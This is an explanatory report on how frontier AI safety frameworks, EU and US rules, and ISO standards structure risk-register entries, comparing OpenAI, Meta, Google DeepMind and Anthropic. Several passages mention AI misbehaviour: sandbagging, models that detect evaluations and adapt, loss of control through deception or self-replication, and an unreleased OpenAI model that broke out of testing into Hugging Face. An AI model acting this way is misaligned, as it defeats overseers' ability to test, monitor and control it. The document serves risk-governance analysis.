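# How frontier AI safety frameworks write down risks: the structure and granularity of risk registers

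## What a risk register is and what a safety framework contains

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it has identified. Each row describes one risk and lists its level, its current status, the safeguards against it and the person responsible for it. Hospitals, banks, engineering firms and government departments keep registers, often in a simple spreadsheet that staff review every few months.

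A frontier AI safety framework is a newer kind of document in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out which severe risks it watches for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. Both risk registers and safety frameworks describe risks in writing, but they developed largely separately. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) remarked in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the companies' early frameworks generally neither build on nor refer to the risk management literature. The two kinds of document also differ in what they mean by "risk".

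### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deliberately defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so both a factory fire and unexpectedly high sales count. The objectives can be any that the organisation sets itself, such as profit, compliance or safety.

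Safety standards define risk more narrowly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety aspects in standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows ISO 31000 for the stages of the risk management process but Guide 51 for content, on the ground that protecting human life is the main objective in a field like frontier AI.

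The choice of definition changes what goes in the register. Suppose a teenager is injured after following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. Under the first definition, a company could record only the lawsuit and the lost customers, since both affect its objectives. Under the second, it has to record the injury. The second definition suits safety frameworks better because they are about severe harm to the public, but a company that fills in an ordinary corporate template can adopt the first without noticing.

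### Source, event, consequence and control

ISO also publishes a vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full. Four of its terms matter most for writing register entries, and the example of a staircase with a loose carpet can explain them.

The loose carpet is the risk source, an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". Somebody tripping is the event, which the vocabulary defines as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". A broken wrist is the consequence, the outcome of an event that affects objectives. Here the objective is to get downstairs safely. A handrail is a control, a measure that maintains or modifies risk.

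According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, one event can have several causes and several consequences. The person on the stairs may trip because of the carpet, a dead bulb or a basket of laundry that hides the step, and the fall may end in a bruise, a broken hip or a smashed lamp. Whoever writes the entry therefore has to choose one path from cause to harm or record several. An event can also be something that fails to happen, such as a hall light that does not come on, and one event can be the source of the next risk. Controls do not always have the intended effect, as when a handrail screwed into crumbling plaster comes loose in someone's grip.

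The same four terms apply to an AI model. Its ability to find flaws in software is a risk source. A criminal gang using that ability to break into a hospital's network is an event, patients missing treatment is a consequence, and a filter that blocks requests for attack code is a control. An entry that reads only "cyber capability" names the risk source, and the reader has to guess the event, consequence and control.

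### The register in the risk management process

Standards divide the risk management process in slightly different ways. Ziosi and colleagues use five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation (which ISO 31000 calls "treatment"). These stages apply to the staircase as follows.

1. In planning, the household decides whose safety counts and how much risk it will put up with.
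2. In identification, it finds the loose carpet and describes what could go wrong. At the end of this stage it is common practice to open the register and write the risk down.
3. In analysis, it works out how likely a fall is and how bad one would be.
4. In evaluation, it compares that result with the limit it set in planning, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. In treatment, it changes the risk. It can take up the carpet (removing the source), fit a rail (lowering the likelihood), put a thick mat at the bottom (softening the consequence), or knowingly live with the danger.

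The row therefore starts as little more than a description, and the later stages add to it. The wording matters because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a risk described only as "stairs".

ISO 31073 has no entry for "risk register", so practice determines what one contains. Ziosi and colleagues say that, besides listing risks, a register should document the scope and assumptions under which people identified them, the methods they used, and the changes between versions, so that an auditor can trace how an entry got there. Without that history, a reader can't tell whether someone ruled out a missing risk or never considered it. The register also ties each risk to a risk owner, which ISO 31073 defines as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage it.

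### Risk before safeguards, after them, and compared with what

A risk level means little unless the reader knows whether it describes inherent risk, which is the level before any safeguards, or residual risk, which is the level that remains once they are in place. For a staircase, the inherent risk is the risk without a rail, and the residual risk is the lower risk with one. In the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, which will not appear in any row of the register.

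AI developers increasingly use a third quantity, marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes to risk relative to a chosen baseline. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the problem in AI is that developers choose different baselines. Some compare their model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

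Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured from, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 2 per cent a year in a world without AI. A first model raises it to 3 per cent, a second to 4 and a third to 5. Each model adds one percentage point to the risk left by its predecessor, so each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Compared with the world without AI, however, the risk has risen by three points and more than doubled by the third model. "Low marginal risk" is therefore almost uninterpretable without a stated baseline, and two companies that both write it may mean quite different things.

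### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, an organisation that studies how to evaluate AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The wider practice dates from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Four more companies joined later.

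*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) commits each signatory to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep a risk below its threshold. The commitments do not prescribe a format for describing a risk, and the thresholds may be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors.

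*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives its member firms' preliminary consensus on what a safety framework should contain. It lists five parts: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. The list is much like the ISO stages, with thresholds where other industries set their criteria for acceptable risk.

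METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with new or fuller versions. It found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Zhipu and Mistral, both original Seoul signatories, had therefore not fully kept their promise more than a year after the deadline.

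Frameworks also change quickly, so anyone who quotes one needs to give the version. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4 and dates versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026.

### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards. The company picks an ability it considers dangerous, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability or comes close, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing the model, and in some cases before developing it further. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

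The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and as current best practice. They are practical because a company can test in advance what a model is able to do, but no laboratory test can show how many criminals will try to misuse it. A capability threshold describes a risk source, whereas American aviation rules address a harmful event and its likelihood by limiting failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, and that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete harm.

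Campos and colleagues would separate the capability threshold from the limit on risk. A company would first state a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then work out which combinations of test results and safeguards keep the risk under that limit. The capability threshold would still be used for measurement, but the limit itself would be stated in terms of harm.

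### Framework, model report and register

Outsiders can usually read a company's description of its risks in two kinds of document, a framework and a model report. The framework sets general policy for successive models. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR (2025), it need only give a "high-level description" of the processes and measures. The model report, which companies often call a system card, gives the test results and safeguards for one particular model. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, also treats the two separately. According to the National Law Review's summary, large developers must publish a framework, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report, and large developers must also send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they specify another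 reasonable schedule.

The third document, the register, stays inside the company. For the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital, the framework might list cyberattacks as a domain and set a threshold, and the model report might give the new model's score on a set of hacking tests. The register, if the company keeps one, would have a row for the hospital attack, with an owner, a risk level and a note of what changed last week.

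Because the third document is private, a risk that is missing from the framework may still be recorded there. The Seoul commitments, in the text held in AGORA, let a company withhold details whose publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, though it should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government. But Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically enumerate ways in which people could misuse their systems, so a risk missing from the framework may well be missing from the private document too. A reader can conclude from a missing entry only that the company has not told the public about the risk. Finding out whether the company has considered it would take a regulator, an auditor or a survey of the kind the Future of Life Institute sends to companies.

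### Structure and granularity

People who call a framework "vague" may be criticizing its structure or its granularity. Structure means which parts of a risk an entry states and whether it keeps them separate. Granularity means how finely the set of risks is divided into entries. The two vary independently, as four ways of recording the same cyber risk show.

| | Loose | Structured |
|---|---|---|
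| **Coarse** | "Cyberattacks" | "Because the model can find and exploit software flaws, attackers may break into an essential service, and the public loses the use of it." |
| **Fine** | "Ransomware in hospitals"; "power grid attacks"; "phishing" | "Because the model can find flaws in hospital software, a criminal gang may lock a hospital's records, and patients miss urgent treatment." "Because the model can find flaws in grid control software, a hostile state may shut down substations, and a region loses power for days." |

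The fine but loose version has three entries where the coarse, loose version has a single word, but none of the three gives a cause or says who gets hurt. The coarse but structured sentence gives a cause and a harm, but it uses a single likelihood for both hospitals and power grids, although the attackers and the defences differ. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, lists how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. "Detailed" could mean either finer or more structured, so a regulator who asks for more detail may not get the kind they wanted.

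Precision, comparability and coverage are useful tests of any of these formats. An entry is precise if two informed readers would agree on what it describes and whether it has happened. It is comparable if a reader can set it beside another company's entry, or last year's version, and see any real differences. Coverage is good if the entries together include the harms that matter, including those that build up slowly without a single identifiable event.

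The tests can conflict. "Cyberattacks" fails the precision test but covers nearly every attack. The two fine-grained, structured entries are far more precise, but neither covers an attack on a water company.

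## How companies' frameworks describe their risks now

A reader can judge a published entry by marking the words that give the cause, the event and the consequence, and then noting what is missing. It also helps to mark how large a harm the company has in mind and what baseline it compares its model with.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold called High for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. This means help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The next column, headed "Associated risk of severe harm", lists a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents.

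The risk source is the model's ability to help. The actors are novices, though the next column calls them "non-state actors". The event is a terrorist attack, and the baseline is tools from 2021. The row doesn't include a consequence, such as illness or death, but a reader can infer one from a footnote on the framework's first page, where OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

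OpenAI also leaves out a step between cause and event. Someone who can make a weapon may not use it, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many novices would try. Nor does it give a starting rate for "significantly increased". Two informed readers could therefore agree, after a set of tests, that a model had crossed the threshold, but disagree about whether the risk in the next column had come about.

### The versions in force

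OpenAI's framework, version 2, is dated 15 April 2025 and is older than three competitors' current frameworks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Meta released version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, the date of its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

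OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

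### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and gives each two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Each level has its own row, with a threshold, an associated risk and a set of safeguards.

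OpenAI describes risks much more fully in some rows than in others. The Critical row for biology is the fullest. Its cause is a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can make a regulated or new agent from start to finish once someone connects the model to the right equipment. The event is the spread of that ability. The consequence is "millions of deaths" and serious disruption to public life, with few defences available.

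In the High row for self-improvement, OpenAI gives a sensible reason to prepare but doesn't identify a harmful event or a victim. A model reaches this threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In the risk column, OpenAI writes that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then it will need to have made progress on its investments in safety and security.

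OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is unusually easy to check. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone with access to the company's development records could check this. But OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator, so the measurement would confirm the acceleration only after it had gone on for months.

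OpenAI keeps a second table for Research Categories, which are capabilities that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Each row pairs a capability with a possible response and has no levels. For sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, the possible response is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

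The Astra announcement gave outsiders a rare look at how OpenAI applies one of its own thresholds. Under its framework, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits, which target flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model can also qualify if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained the threshold as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

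The two wordings are similar but could lead to different conclusions. If an engineer approves the model's plan halfway through and otherwise leaves it alone, a human has intervened but has not guided each step. The shorter wording also omits the severity of the exploits and whether the systems are critical. OpenAI may well have applied the full text internally and simplified it for the public, but readers still have two different descriptions of what Astra can do.

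### Domains, capability levels and hazard lists

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which it sets within each risk domain. Its *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest version adds a new kind of level in some domains, Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less extreme risks (Google DeepMind, 2025, in an update to its announcement of the previous version).

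*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes the extra levels but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. It also notes that Google DeepMind merged two domains, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and machine learning research and development. The framework therefore has one fewer heading than before, and a reader comparing versions could easily conclude that the company had dropped a risk.

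Amazon and Microsoft also use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys its members' practice and describes the domains on which they broadly agree. All six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

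The Forum's description of the CBRN domain has all the parts of a usable risk statement. A model could supply specialised knowledge, identify new agents or improve production methods. People with few resources could then obtain weapons of mass destruction and cause severe, widespread and irreversible harm. The description is very coarse, since a nerve agent and a nuclear bomb share one entry. When a company turns such a description into a threshold, it keeps mainly the part about the model's ability, because it can test that part.

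Three other developers on METR's list describe risks differently. NVIDIA and Cohere list hazards for particular domains, and xAI uses scenarios. A hazard list can include fairly ordinary harms because its items don't have to involve a dangerous new capability. But an item that only names a hazard has the same weakness as "cyberattacks". A scenario normally describes who does what to whom, but it covers only one path out of many.

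### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved away from that scheme and introduced a separate document, the Risk Report. The current policy has sections on the scope, timing and contents of these reports, how Anthropic publishes and redacts them, and how outsiders review them.

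Anthropic strengthened the review in version 3.2, from April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

Someone looking for an entry now has to read both the policy, which gives the general rules, and a Risk Report, which gives Anthropic's assessment at a particular date. A dated report can keep up with a fast-changing model better than a fixed threshold can, but a fixed threshold makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments, because outsiders know beforehand which test result should lead to which safeguard. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, which depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

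### Meta's outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta comes closest to a cause-event-consequence format. It organised version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* around catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. The current document, its 2026 successor, keeps its predecessor's table of outcomes, threat scenarios and example enabling capabilities. It adds a Loss of Control domain to the existing ones for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks.

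Meta first decides which outcomes it must prevent, then uses threat modelling (a structured exercise in imagining how an attack or failure could unfold) to find paths that lead to them. For each path, it identifies the capabilities, and sometimes the tendencies, that a model would need, and tests for them. OpenAI's table instead starts with the capability and works towards the harm.

In Meta's outcome "Cyber 2", a model automatically finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software, resulting in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario column, Meta adds that the flaws would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and that the model must do this for much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The month of expert time is specific enough for a tester to use, but "significant financial loss" is harder to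 test because Meta puts no figure on it.

Meta starts from outcomes because they stay relevant as the technology advances. Models' capabilities will change, but a mass-casualty cyberattack will remain something to prevent. Meta still assesses models by their capabilities, however. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model reaches the "high risk" threshold when its capabilities could substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios. Two evaluators with identical test results could disagree about what counts as "substantially".

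Meta also withholds the full steps of each scenario and the full list of abilities a model would need, while it works out how to balance transparency against security. This is a reasonable precaution with biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario leads to its stated outcome.

### Six entries taken apart

The table below breaks down one entry in the domain format, two from OpenAI and three from Meta. "Missing" means that the entry lacks the information, though the company may supply it elsewhere in its framework.

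| Entry | Actor or cause | Event | Consequence | Size of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, CBRN domain | People with limited resources, helped by a model | They obtain weapons of mass destruction | "severe, widespread, and irreversible harm" | No figure | Abilities once limited to a few well-resourced actors |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novice" actors, helped by a model | Terrorist attack with a known agent | Missing | Missing (defined in a footnote) | Tools available in 2021 |
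| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | A model that does the work of a research engineer | AI development speeds up | Missing | Missing | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | An AI system (attacker not named) | Break-in at an organisation with typical defences | Casualties or financial loss | "large-scale"; "significant" | Cost and time without frontier AI |
| Meta, Chemical and Biological 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | They succeed at complex laboratory work | "Proliferation" of known weapons | "medium-impact" | Missing |
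| Meta, Loss of Control 1 | A model that recognises tests and adapts to them | Test results stop predicting behaviour in use | "Loss of ability to evaluate AI safety before deployment" | Missing | Missing |

Meta's three rows show that a good template does not guarantee comparable entries. The outcome in the cyber row is harm to people or their money. The outcome in the chemical and biological row is that more people can get hold of weapons, which is one step before anybody is hurt. In the Loss of Control row, it is the failure of a safeguard, which may be several steps before anybody is hurt. Meta calls all three catastrophic outcomes, but ranking them by severity would mean comparing different stages of a disaster.

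Meta explains why its account of Loss of Control stops short of specific harms. It argues that many of the harms that could follow, and their timing, are hard to foresee, but that many of the paths to them involve a failure of one or more of the same set of controls. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended. This approach gives testers something definite to look for, but no way to judge how bad a particular failure would be.

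The size of harm is also hard to compare across frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard figure, and puts the economic damage that frameworks address on the scale of tens of billions of dollars. It cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds in damage or more than 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost 50 billion dollars would therefore be catastrophic by the British measure but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

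Baselines differ even more, and the difference can change an assessment's result. OpenAI compares the biological assistance its models give with the tools available in 2021. In the version of its framework the Forum surveyed, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its assessment before safeguards. Microsoft compares its model with the tools and information available now, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon looks for a "material 'uplift'" over other public research or existing tools.

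Suppose a company is testing a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin, and a rival has just released an open-weight model that is equally good at it. The company's model adds a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, but almost nothing compared with what anyone can download today. Two companies with identical models could therefore honestly report opposite results if they used different baselines.

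Even a single company's baseline can be uncertain. The Forum summarised Meta's approach in 2025 as testing whether a model enables something that existing tools, "including other frontier models", do not. In its 2026 framework, Meta compares the outcome with what people could achieve with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. A rival's model therefore raises the baseline under the Forum's summary but not under the 2026 wording.

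### How the frameworks compare with ISO standards

Some of these gaps follow from how companies arrive at their entries. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards, stage by stage.

The standards give a procedure for finding risks rather than a list of them. The procedure covers sources, possible events, possible effects on different groups of people, and the limits of what the organisation knows. The frameworks usually start from a ready-made list. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their assessment process as "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found no clear account of what that involves. Meta comes closer to a real search because it holds workshops with outside experts to look for new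 outcomes and scenarios.

Most of the frameworks also do not state their definition of risk. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, and Microsoft seems to rely on the concept without defining it. This lack of explicit definitions helps explain the uneven entries above, because a company that has not decided whether a risk is a capability, an event or a harm can list any of the three in the same column.

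The memo criticises companies for connecting their thresholds to likelihood and severity only indirectly. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the standard that applies ISO 31000 to AI, an organisation should decide how it will measure consequences and likelihood, and how it will treat several risks in combination. The companies' frameworks link test results to required safeguards, but the reader has to infer how likely or severe the company thinks the harm would be without them. Few companies explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit, modelling its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

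Without that connection, nobody can tell whether the same level means the same risk in two domains. In OpenAI's table, for example, a High rating in biology is associated with more terrorist attacks, and one in self-improvement with a need to have already invested in security. Nothing in the table suggests that these are equally dangerous, yet a news report that a model "reached High" could refer to either.

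Ziosi and colleagues based their memo on public documents, and they acknowledge that companies may record more internally. Some of the documents have since changed. The memo's authors faulted frameworks for not mentioning the limits of companies' knowledge, but Meta concedes in its 2026 text that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario, and that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop. The main criticisms still apply to that text, because its table has fixed domains and gives no probability for any row.

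The frameworks also have strengths, according to the memo. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, a practice that general risk standards rarely describe. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of software that people will probably add to them. Committees review ISO standards every few years, so an ISO standard would have had trouble keeping up with these practices.

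### The case for writing about capabilities

Developers have good reasons, most of them set out by the Frontier Model Forum, for describing what a model can do and saying less about the harm. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for attacks with frontier AI, so any estimate of their likelihood has to come from experts' judgement. Companies also have to write their rules before the risk exists, for models they haven't built yet. And many of the risks involve attackers who choose when and how to act.

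A company can test for a capability before release without knowing how many people are planning an attack, how well a hospital has protected its network or how fast the authorities would respond. Meta similarly describes the path to a catastrophic outcome as very complex, with many elements outside the model.

The Forum also argues that tying safeguards to a capability in this "if-then" way avoids adopting them too early while ensuring they are in place on time. The approach makes companies easier to hold accountable too, because outsiders can ask whether a company ran the test and what the result was, whereas a promise to keep the risk of bioterrorism low would be almost impossible to check.

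According to the Forum, companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs closer attention, and then a separate test to decide whether they can deploy it with safeguards in place. Companies return to facts about the outside world in this second test, where they judge how well the safeguards should work and how resilient society is. It is the natural place to state an event and a consequence, but the published wording is noticeably vaguer than the wording of the capability thresholds. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms.

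The advantage of capability wording also depends on tests that work, and both OpenAI and Meta list abilities that would undermine those tests. OpenAI includes sandbagging in its Research Categories, and Meta's Loss of Control table includes models that can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their answers. If a model can do this, a result below the threshold does not show that the model lacks the capability.

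In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model exposed another weakness when it broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had described a related danger in its framework more than a year earlier. The High row for cybersecurity includes a model that could get past OpenAI's own restrictions, such as its sandbox (an isolated test environment) or its monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

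The company had therefore foreseen the general type of event. But The Next Web reported that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate will be absent when the estimate is too low. The framework lists the safeguards that each level requires, but it has no column for whether they are switched on. A risk register normally gives the status of each control.

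OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. This is also a capability threshold, defined by comparison with a product. Staff can apply it easily, but an outsider can't tell what harm it corresponds to or compare it with another company's threshold.

Later statements put more weight on circumstances. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company assesses at each stage, from research to public release, whether its combined protections are enough for a model's capabilities and access. Access belongs in a risk description because the same model is far more dangerous with an internet connection than without one. OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which it calls an aspiration for now. *Towards safety cases for frontier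 AI training* describes these as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. An argument that a training run is safe has to specify what the run is safe from, so writing one would probably require OpenAI to fill in some of the events and consequences missing from its current table.

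## What laws and codes require companies to write down

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires the largest developers to write about their risks. These requirements already apply in the European Union and California, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold for coverage is 10²⁵ computing operations in training for the EU and 10²⁶ for the three states, according to a comparison by METR (2026). Most of the states' requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

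### How the EU Code has companies find risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and their customers.

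The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

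Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks by listing candidates, analysing the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic.

Under Appendix 1, the company looks for candidates among five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, privacy, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. This range is far broader than the three domains the Frontier Model Forum found in its members' frameworks.

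The company analyses the nature of a candidate risk by checking three essential characteristics, which restate the Act's definition, and six contributing ones, such as whether the harm would come quickly, set off other risks or be hard to reverse. The appendix also lists 37 examples of sources of risk. Fourteen are model capabilities, ten are propensities (tendencies such as making things up or seeking power), and the other thirteen include access to tools, the number of users, and the motivation of people who might misuse the model.

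The Code defines a systemic risk source in almost the same words as ISO's risk source. Company frameworks mostly treat capability as the only cause of risk, and the Code's examples help with this weakness. For an attack on a hospital, a writer could combine three kinds of source listed in the appendix, such as the model's skill at finding software flaws, its open release and the hospital's poor defences.

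The Code's descriptions of the four specified risks are less complete. Only the one for manipulation includes a consequence, which is damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The one for cyber offence includes an event (large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks) and how a model could contribute, by making attacks easier to carry out or more damaging, but no consequence beyond the attack. The one for loss of control includes possible sources, such as deception and self-replication, and an event, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but no resulting harm. A company that copies these descriptions into its framework will start with mostly incomplete entries.

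### Scenarios, estimates and tiers

The missing parts could be added at the next step, Measure 2.2, which requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk. Their number and level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Neither definition specifies whether a scenario needs an attacker, a victim or a size of harm, or how many scenarios a risk such as cyber offence needs.

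How broadly a company writes its risk scenarios affects its other duties. Under the Code, a company can skip some work, such as engaging outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. If its only cyber scenario is "attackers use the model against critical systems", hardly any new model will produce a different one. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, which limits how much a company can gain by writing broad scenarios.

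Measure 3.3 comes closest to requiring a cause and an effect. The company must model each risk, building on its scenarios and using methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A full pathway runs from a source to a harm, so a good risk model would probably contain a cause, an event and a consequence, even if the company didn't write them as a single statement.

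Measure 3.4 then requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It can use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers or words. The Code's examples range from a single label, such as "moderate", to a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The single label combines probability and severity, so a reader can't tell a likely but limited harm from an unlikely disaster.

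Measure 4.1 sets stricter rules for the format. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The definitions may also include propensities or risk estimates. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code thus requires capability thresholds for the risks where companies already relied on them most, and lets the company decide whether to include harm in a tier's definition.

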